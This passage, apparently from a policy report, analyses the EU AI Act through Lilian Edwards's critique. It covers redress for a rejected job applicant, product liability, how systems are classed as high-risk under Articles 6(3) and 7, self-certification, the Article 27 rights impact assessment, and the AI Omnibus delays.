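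Her best options are therefore still outside the Act. Under the GDPR she can ask the employer for her data and complain to the data protection authority, either herself or through an organisation representing her. If the decision was fully automated, she can also demand information about the logic behind it. This right may apply even if the employer says a recruiter made the final choice, because in 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely heavily on it.

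### Compensation

Edwards wanted individual redress for all algorithmic harms, whether through national law, product liability or some other route. She also suggested making a company's liability depend on whether it had fully met its duties under the AI Act.

The Commission proposed something similar in September 2022, in its AI Liability Directive. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken certain duties, including some under the AI Act, a court could have presumed that this caused the system's harmful output. Proving that link would otherwise be one of the hardest parts of the applicant's case, since she cannot see how the software works. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute expected the directive to complement the Act's remedies. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw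 no agreement, and did so later that year.

The EU has replaced its 1985 product liability rules with a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts must also presume that a product was defective if it did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question, which is close to what Edwards had suggested.

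However, the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but the directive does not cover a lost chance of a job or discrimination in itself. The applicant would have to claim under discrimination law or the GDPR, and either way she would need evidence of what the software did with her CV.

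## How systems are classed as high-risk and assessed before use

Most of what the Act offers the rejected job applicant depends on whether the software that ranked her CV is classed as high-risk. In the draft, a list determined which systems were high-risk. Edwards thought the list was arbitrary and the checks that followed from it were too narrow. She proposed that a provider first classify its system by published criteria, then assess its effects on people and society, and only then certify that it met the essential requirements.

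### A list without reasons

Edwards objected that the Commission had not explained why some uses were on the high-risk list and others were not. Without criteria that outsiders could review, the entries were only "political compromises at one point in time". A company could dispute whether its product fell under an entry, but anyone would find it very hard to challenge the entry itself. She cited the Council's November 2021 rewrite, which added insurance and digital critical infrastructure with little or no justification and left out emotion recognition, which many regard as unscientific.

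Article 7 of the draft set criteria only for adding uses to the high-risk list. The Commission could add a use if it fell within the eight areas the list already covered, such as education and employment, and posed a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It had to consider eight factors, including how severe the harm might be, how far people depended on the outcome, whether they were in a weak position relative to the deployer, and how easily the result could be reversed. Because this test compares new uses with old ones, it works badly if nobody knows why the old ones were listed.

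Edwards wanted to use modified Article 7 criteria to classify systems from the start. In its 18 recommendations, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked the Commission to show how it had applied such criteria to each listed system. The Institute also wanted the Commission to be able to add whole new areas, and to give a reasoned response when the public suggested additions.

The Commission defended the list because providers only had to check whether their system was on it, which gave them certainty and left little room to argue that the system wasn't high-risk. Edwards accepted that providers who assessed their own risks might game the test or be too optimistic. She proposed that a third party certify the classification, although she admitted that this would take money and time. It would also be a large task, because the certifier would have to examine systems that turn out not to be high-risk.

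Criteria would not have made the original list of high-risk systems as easy to challenge as Edwards hoped. If the Commission adds to the list without following the criteria in Article 7, a court can annul the addition, because the Commission has to obey the Act. But Parliament and the Council wrote both the criteria and the original list, so a court can test that list only against higher law, such as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Published reasons for the list would still have helped people argue for changes.

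Article 7 of the 2024 Act lists eleven factors instead of eight, and they now also apply when the Commission removes systems from the high-risk list. The new factors are the kind of data a system uses, its autonomy and its benefits. Parliament had voted to let the Commission add new areas to the list and consider harm to the environment, but negotiators dropped both changes.

### How emotion recognition changed class

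The draft treated emotion recognition mainly as a limited-risk technology, which organisations could use if they told people about it. It was high-risk when police or border authorities used it, and its use in job interviews probably fell under the high-risk entry on recruitment. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted to ban it, arguing that it was no more robust than phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

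The final Act partly addresses this criticism. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes it as high-risk elsewhere, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law.

The legislators' reasons in Recital 44 were doubts about the science of emotion recognition, fear of discrimination, and the imbalance of power at work and in education. The imbalance of power matches one of the factors in Article 7, and it explains why an employer faces a stricter rule than a shop that studies its customers' faces. But it does not explain why the police and border authorities may still use emotion recognition, since a suspect or an asylum seeker usually has less power than an employee. Doubts about the science are not an Article 7 factor, and they apply wherever someone uses the system.

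Parliament's position of June 2023 would have banned emotion recognition in policing and border management too, but the negotiators dropped that part. The scope of the resulting ban is therefore better explained by political compromise than by any stated criterion, as Edwards's criticism would suggest.

The institute also considered deepfakes wrongly classed as limited risk, but the 2024 Act kept them in that category. The European Union later used the AI Omnibus to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general-purpose image generator can also fall under the ban if it lacks adequate safeguards. The ban was a response to the spread of "nudification" apps and took effect on 2 December 2026.

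### Criteria for leaving the list

Criteria did enter the law in another place, where they help providers to avoid the high-risk class. The Council's position of December 2022 excluded listed systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted a listed system to count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. The negotiators combined these ideas in Article 6(3), which exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because it does one of the following:

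- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- detects patterns in past human decisions, for example to check whether a teacher has graded inconsistently, without replacing the human assessment; or
- prepares for an assessment, for example by translating the documents.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The software that ranked the applicant's CV almost certainly profiles her, because it evaluates her personal qualities automatically. A program that only converts CVs into a standard format could be exempt.

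The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, enter the system in a public EU database and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask. A market surveillance authority can overrule the provider, and can fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. Parliament had wanted an earlier check, in which providers would notify the authority and it would have three months to object. The negotiators removed this check, which was the closest the legislators came to the outside check that Edwards wanted.

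The result resembles Edwards's proposal without its main safeguard. It also uses different criteria. Those in Article 7 are mostly about how badly a system could hurt people, while the four conditions in Article 6(3) are about how much the system contributes to a decision.

In its 2023 advice for the trilogues, the Ada Lovelace Institute opposed any such "filter". It said it was unclear how anyone would identify a "purely accessory" output, and warned that letting developers and deployers decide might undermine the whole regulation. It asked the negotiators to keep the Commission's list, perhaps letting the new AI Office remove uses by issuing guidance. Yet in the same briefing, the Institute asked for "clear, judicially reviewable criteria" for changes to the list, and complained that nobody could tell which criteria the list was based on.

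These positions are compatible because they concern different decision-makers. The Commission applies criteria to a whole class of systems in public, where others can challenge its reasons, while a provider that applies criteria to its own product writes a file that may never leave the company. The institute was still defending a list whose logic it could not explain, but it could reasonably prefer a list that covers some harmless systems to one from which providers can exempt their own systems. The institute does disagree with Edwards, who would have let providers classify their systems if someone else certified the result.

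### Who certifies the system

Edwards also wanted outside scrutiny of the essential requirements. She pointed to the record of self-regulation in online privacy, especially under Safe Harbour, where companies had largely certified themselves. She weighed the case for scrutiny against its cost, its possible effect on innovation, and the risk that companies would move to countries with weaker rules. The EU could limit the risk of companies moving by requiring certification to enter its market, but some providers might then abandon the market.

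Edwards was open to a compromise in which providers certify their own systems before release and outside auditors check them later, either regularly or after a warning sign. She also suggested making the Act cover less software, which would reduce the total cost. But EDRi and Access Now had warned that limiting the Act to machine learning would leave out harmful systems. For example, SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, did not use advanced machine learning.

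The final Act kept self-certification for nearly all listed systems. The European Union confirmed in the AI Omnibus that biometric systems are the only listed systems that currently involve outside certifiers, and even their providers can often avoid outside certification by following harmonised standards. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute criticises the Act for relying too much on self-certification and for its wide exceptions, which she attributes to lobbying by technology companies and member states.

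### Why Edwards wanted another assessment

The Commission's draft mentioned risks to fundamental rights about 80 times, by Edwards's count, but required no general assessment of them. The essential requirements came closest, but they applied only to high-risk systems and so excluded most of the AI that consumers encounter every day, such as search engines, content moderation and targeted advertising. Only three of the articles on these requirements referred to fundamental rights, mostly in passing, and none covered freedom of thought or due process.

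The requirements also focused on individuals. An algorithm can sort people into groups that have no name and no protection in discrimination law, such as people who shop at night and live in certain postcodes. If it treats such a group badly, each member may have a weak case even when the harm to the group is large.

The other candidate was the data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, which an organisation must carry out before processing personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. Edwards describes it at one point as compulsory for all machine learning that uses personal data, which overstates the duty. But she was right that it could not fill the gap. Companies could avoid it by claiming their data was anonymous or synthetic. The GDPR does not require them to publish the assessment, does not clearly require them to repeat it after a set time, and makes little provision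 for affected people to take part.

Edwards's proposed assessment would have asked whether a system works, whether anyone needs it, and whether it respects human dignity. It would also have covered effects on groups, society and the environment, and how people might misuse the system against the vulnerable. Providers would have published the results, partly so that smaller companies could use them as templates. Because the assessment would have come before certification, developers could have responded to early warnings by redesigning the system while that was still cheap.

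Edwards had serious doubts about assessing every AI system. She thought it would be costly, especially for deployers, and would create uncertainty for investors. It might also duplicate both the essential requirements and the GDPR's assessment. She wrote that impact assessments could never be a "silver bullet". They create accountability only if a regulator or the public can act on them, and she considered the draft's enforcement weak. She also doubted that one set of aims could suit everything the Act called AI, and thought that separate assessments for fields such as labour might work better.

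These doubts left the scope of Edwards's proposal unclear. She criticised the draft Act for not requiring an assessment of all AI systems, but her detailed conditions concern assessments added to the requirements for high-risk systems.

### From Article 29a to Article 27

Parliament adopted a fundamental rights impact assessment in June 2023, as Article 29a of its position. The negotiators kept it as Article 27 but cut it down considerably.

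| | Edwards's proposal (2022) | Parliament's Article 29a (2023) | Article 27 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Providers and deployers | Deployers | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance |
| Which systems | All AI systems, or perhaps only high-risk ones | Listed high-risk systems, except in critical infrastructure | Listed high-risk systems, except in critical infrastructure |
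| What they examine | Rights, groups, society, the environment, and whether the system is needed | Rights, vulnerable groups, the environment, and a plan to reduce harm | Risks to the people and groups affected, human oversight, and measures if harm occurs |
| Consultation of affected people | Required | Required as far as possible, except for small companies | Not required |
| Publication | The assessment | A summary, from public authorities and the largest platforms | A summary, from public authorities other than police, migration and border authorities |
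| Outside check | An accredited third party, or later audits | Notice to the authority | Notice of the results to the authority |

The most important loss, which the table does not show, is the rule in Article 29a that a deployer could not use a system if it found no way to reduce the risks. Under Article 27, the deployer describes what it will do if the harm occurs, sends the completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority and can go ahead without waiting for approval.

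The private employer that rejected the applicant doesn't have to make this assessment, but a city council using the same software does, as does a government department that uses AI to decide on welfare benefits. Article 27 addresses two of Edwards's complaints, because it mentions groups and requires deployers to consider their own use of a system. Otherwise it resembles a record of planned precautions more than the inquiry she had in mind. The coalition of rights groups had good reason to regret the loss of consultation, since a deployer may not notice a risk that is obvious to the people affected.

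Another weakness is that, under Article 27, a deployer makes the assessment before first use and updates it only if the deployer considers that something relevant has changed. The Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed evaluations after release because a facial recognition system can pass a bias test in the laboratory and still discriminate on the street.

There is little reason to credit Edwards with Article 27. Four months before her paper, the organisations behind the open letter of November 2021 had asked for deployers to assess and publish the effects on fundamental rights. Her institute recommended such an assessment only in 2023, when it supported Parliament's version.

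The AI Omnibus addressed Edwards's worry about duplication by letting deployers refer to their data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, wherever it already covers a point. The AI Office must also design its questionnaire to allow this. This saves work, but a deployer that copies a weak data protection assessment will repeat its gaps.

### The postponement and the guidelines

The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 to the listed uses and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The AI Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators delayed the rules mainly because technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August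 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

The European Union also narrowed the high-risk class for products. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements under the machinery law.

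The Commission had proposed to abolish registration for systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3). Parliament and the Council kept it, calling it "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, but they deleted from the form the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. A journalist or campaign group will see that a provider claims, for example, that its system performs only a "preparatory task", but not why. The provider must still keep its full assessment for the authorities. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation BEUC thought the Omnibus deal weakened key protections, while industry groups wanted deeper simplification.

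Providers still need to know where the exemption ends. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but it missed that deadline. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, with separate parts on general principles, products and listed uses. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt's *AI Act*. The compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but news coverage up to early December does not mention that it has done so.

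Even the final guidelines will not be legally binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge, in the part on general principles, that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court is unlikely to rule on Article 6(3) soon, because the exemption does not apply until December 2027.
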